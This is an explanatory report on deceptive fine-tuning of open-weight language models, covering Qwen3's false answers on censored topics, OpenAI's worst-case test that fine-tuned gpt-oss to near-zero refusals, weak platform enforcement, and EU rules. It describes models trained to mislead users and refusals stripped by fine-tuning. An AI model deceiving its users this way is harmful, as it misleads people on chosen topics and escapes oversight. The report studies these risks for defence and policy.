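Censorship may be the closest thing to deceptive fine-tuning in ordinary use. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. If the developer intended those falsehoods, the models are deceiving a very large number of people on chosen topics. But the developer may only have wanted the models to avoid these subjects, and outsiders can't tell from the answers which it intended.

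### Why a real case would be hard to notice

A user who believes a chatbot's false answer has no reason to complain, and one who notices it is false will probably assume it is an ordinary mistake. An investigator who identified the affected topic would still have to find out what the trainer intended.

Random checks by a hosting platform would rarely catch a deceptive model. If one model in 10,000 is deceptive and the platform audits 1,000 at random, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including a deceptive model.

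The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Deceptive fine-tuning may also be rare, because attackers have easier options. An operator can put an instruction to deceive in the system prompt, and a criminal who wants passwords can build a fake page, as the outage campaign did. Fine-tuning is worth the extra trouble mainly for an attacker who expects others to inspect the prompt, or who wants a downloaded model to keep misleading people on systems the attacker doesn't control.

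### What developers test before releasing weights

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) points out that once people have downloaded the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model and OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Testing only the released version would miss this danger, so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its own model as an attacker might.

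In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They used additional reinforcement learning to bring the larger gpt-oss model's refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

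The researchers tested whether the tuned model would reach the level that OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They compared the tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On the four biology tests they ran themselves, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

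OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues also examined how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. In biology, the tuned model was generally the best open-weight model tested, but usually by a small margin. The researchers didn't fine-tune the competing models, so the true margin may be smaller.

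The study is a good example of how to test weights before release, although OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release. Its reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. According to an expert report that WXXI News cites, open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so newer releases need their own tests.

Other developers describe their testing in less detail. Google told the Financial Times that it puts its open models through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

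OpenAI's study covered harm to third parties and didn't include fine-tuning gpt-oss to mislead its users. Part of its approach would transfer poorly to testing for deception. Fine-tuning the model for biology measures how much dangerous ability an attacker can add, but any fluent model can already write a false sentence. Such a test would have to measure how convincing the tuned model is, how long it can keep up a falsehood, and whether an auditor can detect the deception.

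Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data offers even less protection against deception. OpenAI used about half as much of several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores when they compared it with a similar model. Deception requires no special knowledge that a developer could leave out, because a model that has the information to report truthfully that a product failed its inspection can also state falsely that it passed.

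### What hosts and modifiers have to do

According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Hugging Face's content policy forbids intentionally deceptive content, including disinformation and phishing. A model trained to misstate a product's safety record would seem to break this rule. The company can remove content and suspend or close accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies.

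The policy is hard to enforce. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which introduced an earlier version, Hugging Face said it preferred to help users and model publishers settle disputes together and would intervene only when necessary. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. He also questioned how the platform applies its rules on uncensored models, an issue that Nvidia's purchase of the company has made more prominent.

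Image tools showed a similar gap. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit in which seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site undressed a woman in a test picture, although the site's policy forbids sexual images made without consent. Those violations were easy to see, and some publishers of uncensored language models advertise them as uncensored. The publisher of a deceptive model would hide the deception, so a platform that struggles to police openly labelled models is unlikely to find deceptive ones.

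In the European Union, a person or company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become legally responsible as the provider of the modified version. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few fine-tuning jobs come near it. According to OpenAI, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so a modifier would need about 700,000 hours on the same chips to reach the threshold. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, whereas a model can learn to lie about one topic from a small dataset.

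Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold must document their changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data they used. These duties cover only the modification and don't require the model's answers to be true.

The EU's AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This rule fits deceptive chatbots better and applies no matter how little computing power the trainer used. It could cover a chatbot that hides a product's dangers from buyers, but a regulator would have to discover the deception and show that it was deliberate.
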